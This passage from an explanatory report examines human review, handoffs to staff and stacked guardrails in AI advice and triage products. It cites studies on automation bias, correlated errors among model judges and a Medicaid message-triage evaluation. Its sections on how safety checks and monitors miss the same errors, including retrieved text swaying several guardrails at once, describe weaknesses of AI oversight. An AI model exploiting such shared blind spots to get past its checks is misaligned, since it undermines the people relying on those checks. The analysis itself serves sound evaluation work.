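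Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found that bad AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are without it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Suggestions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while suggestions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

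These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much bad advice a reviewer can tolerate. If a share b of the suggestions is of the biased kind, the average effect on accuracy is

2.9 × (1 − b) − 11.3 × b,

which falls below zero when b is more than about 20%. This threshold belongs to one experiment and doesn't transfer directly to advice about benefits. But it shows why a product's accuracy on most questions can be a poor guide to whether it helps staff. A single bad suggestion did about four times as much harm as an ordinary one did good.

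*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that experience only partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
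|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a deployer who tested staff only on correct suggestions would not learn which of them could catch an error.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group with sound suggestions. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its output critically.

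Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and a supervisor at Citizens Advice may well do better, because Caddy's drafts include links and it is easier to check a sentence against a web page than to decide whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. But the supervisor may have dozens of drafts waiting, and a draft that leaves out an exception could lead them to miss it too, the same kind of error that occurred in the flight experiment.

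Adding a reviewer doesn't always improve on the AI alone either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Review is therefore most useful on topics where staff do better than the model, and a deployer can only find those topics by testing both.

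### Evidence for remedies

The most obvious remedy is to show reviewers the reasons behind a suggestion, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than the 11.3-point fall without explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A link to a source is more useful than these explanations if the reviewer opens it, but the link alone may make a draft look more reliable than it is.

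Requiring people to think before they see the suggestion works better. In *To Trust or to Think*, Bučinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to do this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. For example, some had to make their own choice first, and others had to wait for the suggestion. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

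*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Working in pairs reduced neither. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported better results from making people answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This might not work for a supervisor who is also accountable for clearing the queue.

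Reviewers may also become less effective as the model improves and errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reading drafts works the same way, supervisors will catch a smaller share of errors when 1% of drafts contain one than when 20% do.

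For serious topics, an advice service could ask the supervisor to note the expected answer, or at least open the main source, before seeing the draft. Doing this for every question would use up much of the time the product saves. The service could also add a few drafts with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The count measures the reviewers' sensitivity directly, and the added drafts keep errors from becoming so rare that staff stop looking for them. If a reviewer approves one of these drafts, the software must stop it from reaching an adviser.

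### How many staff the queue needs

All of these remedies take staff time, as do the questions that the system defers. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions over an eight-hour day and passes 10% of them to staff, who spend 12 minutes on each. That makes 12.5 cases an hour, and the average number of people busy at any moment is

12.5 × 12/60 = 2.5.

Three people would therefore have spare time on average, but a queue would still form because questions arrive irregularly and some cases take longer than others. Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering, estimates the wait. It assumes that questions arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely and that nobody gives up waiting.

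| Share deferred | Staff on duty | Average wait | Users who wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 17 minutes | 38% |
| 10% | 4 | 3 minutes | 5% |
| 20% | 6 | 7 minutes | 17% |
| 20% | 7 | 2 minutes | 3% |

If the deferral rate doubles and the service still has four staff on duty, 25 cases arrive each hour but the staff can handle only 20. The queue grows by five an hour, and by closing time 40 people are waiting, the last of them for two hours. The service needs seven staff on duty to restore a short wait. That is slightly less than double because a larger team copes better with irregular arrivals, but it doesn't allow for breaks, training or leave.

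Coverage has meanwhile fallen only from 90% to 80%, which may not look alarming on a dashboard. A stricter threshold, a new model or a change in benefit rules could easily cause such a fall. A busy period can also lengthen waits without any change in the deferral rate. If half of the day's 100 deferred questions arrive within two hours, or 25 an hour, the wait with four staff reaches half an hour.

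Review before release needs a different calculation because staff see every question. At two minutes per draft, checking 1,000 drafts over eight hours takes an average of 4.2 reviewers. At six minutes, which leaves time to open the sources and look for exceptions, it takes 12.5. The four-minute figure for Caddy covers both drafting and approving an answer, so it does not measure how long a supervisor spends checking. A manager who is short of staff can shorten the queue by having reviewers check faster, and the approval rate may not change.

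The rule for deciding when to defer assigned every handoff the same penalty. In a full queue, each new case also delays everyone behind it, so the penalty should be higher at busy times. A deployer could respond by letting the system answer more questions alone when staff are busy, but users would then get riskier advice at those times. For serious topics, it is safer to keep the threshold unchanged and offer a call back at a stated time.

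### Handoffs that fail

The simplest failure is that no one is on duty. A chatbot that runs all night may pass questions to a team that works office hours, and outside those hours it misleads users if it says it is connecting them to an adviser. The software should check the rota before it offers a transfer. If no one is available, it should tell the user when someone will be and, for emergencies, give a number that is staffed at that hour.

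In other cases, the transfer goes through but the context gets lost, so the user has to start again. Staff need the user's question as the user worded it, the details the user has already given, anything the product has told the user, and the reason for the deferral. The reason matters because a question that the system deferred over two conflicting pages needs different work from one it deferred over a crisis word. Staff also need the retrieved passages, if they have permission to see them.

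It is harder to decide whether the handoff should include the model's draft. A draft can save typing, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a wrong one will mislead some staff, and the system deferred the question because its confidence in the answer was low. Showing staff the draft only after they have looked at the question and sources seems a reasonable compromise.

A user may also reach someone who understands the problem but can't fix it. For a customer who needs a refund, an agent who can only read out the refund policy is no more useful than a chatbot and costs more. Deployers planning handoffs should list the decisions users are likely to need and check that someone on the receiving team can make them.

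The last failure can make a product look successful. In *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Brinsa (2026) describes "containment", the industry's term for conversations that never reach an employee. Customers who give up count as contained, as do those who get an answer. Suppose 700 of a chatbot's 1,000 users never reach staff, and 150 of those 700 leave without help. The containment rate is 70%, but the chatbot has resolved only 55% of the problems. That figure would be lower still if it excluded people who were satisfied with a wrong answer.

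Pricing can encourage the same mistake. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This is fairer to the buyer, who would otherwise pay twice, but it gives a vendor a reason to avoid handoffs. The buyer should therefore check whether the vendor charges for abandoned conversations as successes.

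### Rules on reaching a person

Some governments have begun to regulate handoff. On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against what it calls "doom loops" in customer service. As Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, the rules would require businesses to disclose automated systems, let customers talk to a person, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner".

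Under the proposal, it would be a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice for a business that promises customer service to repeatedly and unreasonably send people to irrelevant menus, or to repeatedly give them unresponsive or erroneous information. The proposal is therefore partly a rule about accuracy. It also covers old-fashioned phone menus, because it defines an automated system by whether a person is speaking.

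Brinsa explains that if a business offers customers no route to a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, though the business can try to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. When nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business may instead offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, the hours when staff are available, and a message service that gives a time for the reply.

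One anonymous comment on the proposal shows why even the last of these could help. The writer spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system to leave information that staff had asked for, and wanted only a voicemail inbox.

The city would also require records that make containment harder to misuse. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, businesses would have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer and those involving customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Frequent repeat visits would suggest that many "resolved" problems were still open. The logs would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether the person fixed the problem.

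The rules were still a proposal on 4 November (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). California's governor had signed a similar law three weeks before the announcement, although the city's administration describes the rules as the first of their kind in the country.

That law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) describes the duty as a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment. A report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the appointment must be within one business day. Penalties can reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000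 for each later one.

An earlier version of the bill set a five-minute limit, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised as too rigid. The queue example partly supports this objection. With four staff and a 10% deferral rate, about 5% of users wait more than 15 minutes, but 17% wait more than five. Meeting a five-minute limit for 95% of users would require a fifth staff member, who would be idle much of the time. The final law is also easier to meet during a sudden rush because it allows appointments.

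However, a good-faith standard is harder to enforce than a fixed limit, and a scheduled call helps only if the company makes it. One reader of the Slashdot report predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim the customer had not picked up. A log of each attempted call's time and outcome would help settle such a dispute.

California's law covers large private businesses and New York's proposal targets companies, so neither is likely to give people the right to reach a human at a charity or government department. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill warns that endless automated replies are especially harmful to people with urgent questions about legal rights, debts or healthcare. Many of those people turn to public bodies and charities first.

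## Adding the layers together

No check in the design catches every error, and few vendors claim that one does. The usual argument is that several imperfect checks make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for developers, describes guardrails as "a layered defense mechanism" and recommends several specialised ones because a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection. Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. An accident gets through only where the holes line up, so the amount of protection depends on how often that happens.

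### How much a second check adds

Suppose 10% of a product's answers are wrong, and the product has two checks that each catch 80% of wrong answers. If the checks miss errors independently, the second catches 80% of the errors that got past the first, so 0.4% of all answers (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) are wrong and still reach users.

But the errors that got past the first check are probably harder to spot than average. If the second check catches only 30% of them, the share is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014, or 1.4%.

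| Of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong | Misses independent | Misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first check catches | 80 | 80 |
| Errors the second check catches among those 80 | 64 | 74 |
| Errors the second check catches among the other 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Errors that reach users | 4 | 14 |

In both columns, the second check catches 80 of the 100 errors when tested alone. A vendor can therefore quote accurate figures for each check and still be wrong about the two together by a factor of more than three. To find out which column applies, a deployer has to run the second check on the errors the first one missed.

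Multiplying the layers' failure rates can overstate a product's safety, and the possible overstatement grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which five layers each fail 1% of the time, and the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. The paper states that the failures must be independent for this to hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", but a product's layers may well not be independent.

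Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for two checks that pass the same wrong answer. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of zero gives the 0.4% result, and about 0.63 gives the 1.4% result. With a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing and 2% of answers are wrong and reach users.

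### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to disagree with the mistakes they still make.

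A model seems to be particularly bad at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical questions about images was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's. This is a concern for products such as GOV.UK Chat, where the same model apparently writes the draft and checks it.

Gorbett and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, using a checker from another company, helped little. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, mostly by reading signals from the models' internal calculations. With one way of reading the signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce the wrong answers reaching users from about 10 per 1,000 to about 8. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only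 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The choice of models mattered far more, since the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs. A deployer should therefore choose the checker that makes the fewest errors on the deployer's own questions, and give only a little weight to whether it comes from a different maker.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a groundedness check does. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

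9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count for only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

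Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. A third of the items were chosen because people disagreed about them most, so some of the "errors" are probably defensible readings. The result is still a good reason not to pay for nine judges when one well-chosen judge does as well.

Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A product that hands a question to staff only when its models disagree would therefore miss many of their errors.

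With three or more layers, a deployer also can't work out the combined failure rate from tests of pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that two sets of models can have the same error rates and the same correlations between pairs, yet differ in how often every model fails at once. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models in the study were wrong, while estimates based on the pairs predicted just over 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

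### The same missing page and the same unusual wording

Checks can also fail together because they receive the same input. In the heating grant example, the drafting model and the groundedness check both read text that omitted the exception for public landlords.

Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong answers in the earlier example leave out an exception because the search didn't retrieve it. Then at least 1% of all answers will be wrong and reach users, however many checks compare them with the retrieved text. A second search with different settings or a member of staff who knows the rules might find the exception, but a reviewer who reads only the retrieved passages probably won't.

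Retrieved text can also push several guardrails towards "safe" at once, given how often it flipped their verdicts in the tests described earlier.

Unusual wording may also affect several layers at once. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on more than 6,000 clinical scenarios, changing details such as the patient's gender or the tone of the message but not the medical situation. The models' recommendations shifted more than the physicians' did. This makes it plausible that several models would go wrong on the same message, though the study doesn't show that they do. If a patient's slang causes the model that writes the answer to miss a danger, a model that checks for danger may miss it too.

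### Combining rules with model judges

Checks that work in different ways are less likely to share blind spots. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. A good check would have blocked 560 of them. The checks were a set of 174 fixed text patterns and four model judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
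|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The multiplication argument worked for the first pair but was wrong by a factor of almost five for the second. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company.

Yang's results also show that a check's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but groups of three judges had already stopped every additional action it caught. A crude blocklist missed 86% of dangerous actions but still caught two or three that each group of judges had let through.

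These results may overstate how well the rules work, because the rules and the test cases came from the same project and no attacker tried to get round them. The rules missed 52.9% of actions in less familiar areas, and on another team's collection their misses overlapped much more with the judges'. The equivalent for an advice product would be fixed checks that compare amounts and dates in an answer with the source page, or reject a page after its end date. These would catch only some errors, but might catch some that a model judge misses.

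The way an evaluator counts deferrals can also change the result. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if deferring an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it didn't. Changing the counting method reversed five of the study's conclusions. A vendor should count a deferred question as a caught error only if someone is there to answer it.

### Requiring one flag or two

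When two checks look for the same fault, the product can act if either one flags an answer or only if both do. Suppose each check in the original example also wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, so its specificity is 90%. If these false alarms are independent, the two rules work like this:

| Rule | Errors flagged, of 100, if misses are independent | Errors flagged, of 100, if misses overlap | Correct answers flagged, of 900 |
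|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Either check flags | 96 | 86 | 171 |
| Both checks flag | 64 | 74 | 9 |

Acting when either check flags an answer raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because a correct answer has two chances of a false alarm. Acting only when both flag it does the opposite, and can never catch more errors than the less sensitive check alone.

Under the either-flag rule, the second check is less useful when the two checks miss many of the same errors. It adds 81 false alarms whether or not the misses overlap, but with overlap it catches only 6 more errors instead of 16. By the cost rule for deferral, adding it may still be worthwhile if a wrong answer is far worse than a handoff. In practice, false alarms may overlap too, which would bring both figures in the last column closer to 90.

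When two checks look for different faults, a flag from either one should be enough to keep the answer from the user. For example, an answer that invents a deadline should not reach the user just because the harm filter found nothing dangerous in it.

### The Medicaid messaging study

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested hundreds of combinations on real messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each tool's task was to triage the messages by identifying any that described a hazard, such as a child's overdose or a worsening mental illness, and not to write advice.

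The test set had 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients, sent between January 2023 and November 2025. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing the tools' predictions or, at first, each other's labels. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and a senior physician decided the rest. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages, or about one in twelve.

Basu and colleagues tested thirteen tools: a set of keyword rules, two standard statistical classifiers, four versions of decision software built for the patients' care network, and six versions of language models. The language models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without retrieval, and all were instructed to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The researchers decided in advance that a tool would need at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to work without a physician. Those thresholds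 are a little lower than the 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity of an American device that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor.

| Tool or combination | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 6.1% | 98.3% |
| Logistic regression, a simple classifier | 97.0% | 9.3% |
| The network's software for recommending actions | 42.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
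| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| At least three of the thirteen tools flag | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| Recommending software and logistic regression both flag | 41.8% | 80.9% |

No tool or combination reached both targets. If a tool flagged messages at random, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%. Meeting both targets requires a sum of 160%, and the best-balanced combination, the three-vote rule, reached 126%.

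The study reports 217 ensembles, which pool the tools' verdicts, and 156 cascades, in which two tools must both flag a message. The search was narrower than these counts suggest. The ensembles were 13 voting rules, two kinds of averaging at 101 thresholds each, and two rules for the top three tools. For the cascades, the study counts each pair of tools twice, once in each order, although order doesn't affect the result. Only one of the 78 distinct pairs could have reached 80% sensitivity, because only two tools exceeded 80% alone. That pair caught 91.5% of hazards but had a specificity of 16.7%.

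This doesn't undermine the main result, because the tools themselves were weak, and no voting rule can recover much information that none of them captured. The best of the tools that gave a probability scored 0.61 at separating hazards from harmless messages, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

The study also tested a four-part design based on published frameworks for assuring health AI. It combined a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieval and a trained classifier, and it flagged a message only if both the classifier and the language model did. None of the seven classifiers tried in it met the target, and none could have, because the design could not catch more hazards than its language model, Claude with retrieval, which caught 21.8% alone. The study did not run a content filter but assumed it would let every message through, so it tested only three of the four parts.

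### Overlap between the language models

Adding Gemini to Claude under the either-flag rule caught no additional hazards, because Gemini flagged only three and Claude had flagged them all. Claude and GPT-5.5 were more evenly matched. The study reports how often both flagged a message, which lets us work out how often at least one did.

| Rule | Hazards flagged, of 165 | Harmless messages flagged, of 1,835 |
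|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 49 | 237 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 53 | 252 |
| Either flags | 63 | About 322 |
| Both flag | 39 | About 167 |

If their misses had been independent, the two models together would have caught 86 hazards instead of 63. The correlation between their misses was about 0.66, slightly higher than in the 1.4% example, although the models come from different companies. Some of this overlap presumably came from messages that any reader would find hard to interpret. Whatever the cause, a deployer who added a second model would still miss most of the hazards that got past the first.

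### Retrieval on scripted and real messages

The language models with retrieval received eight similar messages from a separate set of 1,280, each with the physicians' label. Basu and colleagues tested this setup on the real messages and on 41 physician-written cases, 27 of which described hazards.

| Model | Scripted cases, without and with retrieval | Real messages, without and with retrieval |
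|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% → 100% | 29.7% → 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% → 100% | 32.1% → 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% → 74.1% | 1.8% → 2.4% |

The figures are sensitivities. On real messages, Claude with retrieval missed almost four in five hazards. A developer who had tested only the scripted cases would have concluded that retrieval let Claude catch every hazard.

Part of the fall came from Claude being more cautious about flagging. With retrieval, it flagged 187 real messages instead of 286, and its specificity rose from 87.1% to 91.8%. But the sum of its sensitivity and specificity fell slightly, so retrieval did not simply move its threshold for flagging.

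Basu and colleagues suggest that the search found less useful examples for the real messages because of how patients write. Colloquial language appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the scripted messages may have been easier in other ways, since they were designed to show typical hazards.

The result is weak evidence about retrieval in products that answer questions from guidance. These models classified each message using labelled examples from other patients, and clinical guidelines might help where those examples didn't. The gap between scripted and real messages is more likely to appear in advice products too, because their users also write in their own words.

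Several authors have ties to the network through the care company Waymark, and physicians from the network supplied the labels. The main finding is unfavourable to the network's software, so bias in its favour is less of a worry there. But the article also recommends one of the network's tools, or an equivalent classifier, as a first screen for clinicians. Ordinary logistic regression gave the best results for such a screen.

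### Screening with clinician review

Basu and colleagues also looked for ways to use the tools with clinicians, who would read the flagged messages, and they highlight two workflows. The first uses logistic regression with a threshold chosen to catch at least 85% of hazards. The second sends clinicians any message that at least two of the thirteen tools flag.

| Per 1,000 messages, with 82.5 hazards | Logistic regression | At least two tools flag |
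|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 729 | 878 |
| Hazards flagged | 70.5 (85.5%) | 77.5 (93.9%) |
| Hazards that random flagging at the same rate would catch | 60.1 (72.9%) | 72.4 (87.8%) |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 85.5%, but it flags 72.9% of messages, and flagging that share at random would catch 72.9% of the hazards on average. The classifier therefore catches about 10 more hazards per 1,000 messages than random flagging would, which roughly halves the number missed, from 22 to 12. It would probably do somewhat worse on new messages, because the researchers chose its threshold by searching the results on the test messages.

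The benefit to clinicians is also small. The first workflow spares them 271 messages per 1,000, and one in 23 of those describes a hazard. The second spares them 122, of which one in 24 does. Even if reading a message takes five minutes, the workflows save clinicians only about two hours for each hazard missed, and few clinics would accept missing a child's overdose to save that much time.

Both sensitivity figures assume that clinicians recognise every hazard in the queue. Reviewers make mistakes, especially when most of what they read is harmless, and about nine in ten flagged messages here are harmless. If reviewers recognised 90% of the hazards they saw, the first workflow would catch 77% of all hazards, below the study's minimum of 80%, and the second would catch 85%. The second workflow also escalates a message without review if seven or more tools flag it, and three-quarters of those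 messages were harmless.

The tools may be more useful for deciding which messages to read first. At least four tools flagged each of 506 messages out of the 2,000, and these contained 79 of the 165 hazards. If a clinic read every message but started with those that had the most flags, it would reach almost half of the hazards in about the first quarter of the queue. Basu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

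## Testing a safety claim

Basu and colleagues could reach a clear verdict because they set their targets in advance and used real patient messages. Vendors often offer much less, perhaps a single percentage with no account of how they measured it. Anyone judging or making a safety claim can check it against six steps.

1. Define the error and its severity before testing. The definition should settle whether an omission counts, and it should sort errors by what would happen to a user who acted on them.
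2. Draw questions at random from real use, including those that the product declined or passed to staff. Rare but dangerous topics need extra questions, with their results kept separate.
3. Test each part and then the whole. A test of the search or a guardrail locates a fault, but only a test of final answers gives the error rate that users face.
4. Grade blind. Graders should not know which product or version wrote an answer, or see each other's grades, and some answers should go to two graders to reveal how often specialists disagree.
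5. Report the number of cases, the number of errors and the range of rates that fit them.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or documents.

Developers usually test each version of the product on a fixed set of questions so that they can compare versions directly. But they also tend to tune the product until it does well on that set, so each round of testing needs some new questions too.

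### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a product makes a serious error in a share p of its answers. The chance that n randomly chosen answers contain no such error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each answer independently has a probability p of containing a serious error, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. A tester who finds no serious errors in 300 answers can claim a rate under 1% with 95% confidence, because a product with a higher rate would produce that result less than one time in 20. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n for any large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the tester finds even one error, supporting the same claim requires more cases.

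| Claimed rate of serious errors | Cases needed if none has an error | If one has | If five have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1,050,000 |

A good product can fail a test that is too small. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that a sample of 300 answers will include at least one, and the tester then can't support a claim of "under 1%" without grading more answers. The tester should choose a larger sample and fix its size at the start, because a vendor that keeps drawing new sets of 300 will eventually get one without a serious error.

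The bound also assumes that graders recognise every error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Three hundred questions from ten users, or about one page of guidance, provide less information than 300 unrelated ones. The bound applies to the average error rate across all questions, and the rate on a single topic may be higher. If only nine of the 300 questions concern immigration and graders find no errors in those answers, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 28% on that topic.

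### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". In September 2024 the company settled with Texas after a state investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the company with patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024).

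By the rule of three, supporting the advertised rate would take about 300,000 graded summaries with no severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but grading enough of them would take a long time. If a clinician takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. A more realistic sample of 3,000 would show almost nothing about a rate this low, because it would have a 97% chance of containing no severe hallucinations if the true rate were one in 100,000, and a 74% chance if the rate were ten times higher.

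Automatic screening doesn't remove the problem. Suppose software checks 300,000 summaries and flags 3,000, and clinicians read all the flagged summaries plus 3,000 unflagged ones. If they find no severe errors in the unflagged sample, the upper bound on the error rate for all unflagged summaries is still one in 1,000, a hundred times the advertised rate. To lower that bound without reading more summaries, the company would need strong evidence that its software almost never misses a severe error, which means testing it on many known severe errors.

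Texas did not publish a corrected rate in its press release, and the settlement does not establish how often the software was wrong. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it stood by its hallucination rate and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement, an assurance of voluntary compliance, lasts five years, but the state can end it after one if Pieces asks. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the products.

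A hospital considering such a claim should ask how many summaries clinicians graded, how many severe errors they found and what they counted as severe. The definition matters because a narrow enough one can make almost any rate true. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" with the same figure, below 0.001%.

### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% measures

GDS has published far more about how it tests GOV.UK Chat. It uses six criteria, and the heating grant from earlier sections can illustrate a failure to meet each one.

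| Criterion | What GDS looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved guidance | It gives a deadline that the pages do not contain |
| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and out-of-scope questions get a suitable response | The product declines a question about the grant's amount |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives £250 instead of £300 |
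| Factual completeness | It includes all necessary details | It omits the exception for council tenants |
| Reliability | Answers and performance are consistent | The same tenant is eligible in one answer and ineligible in the next |
| Reputational safety | It avoids inappropriate or inaccurate statements | It criticises a political party's housing policy |

GDS accepted a change only if it improved at least one criterion without making another worse. It tested the complete system as well as individual components, such as the question router. It used model judges and other automatic measures to compare each version's answers with reference answers. Experts from GDS and other departments graded answers and read conversation logs, and outside teams tried to provoke bad behaviour.

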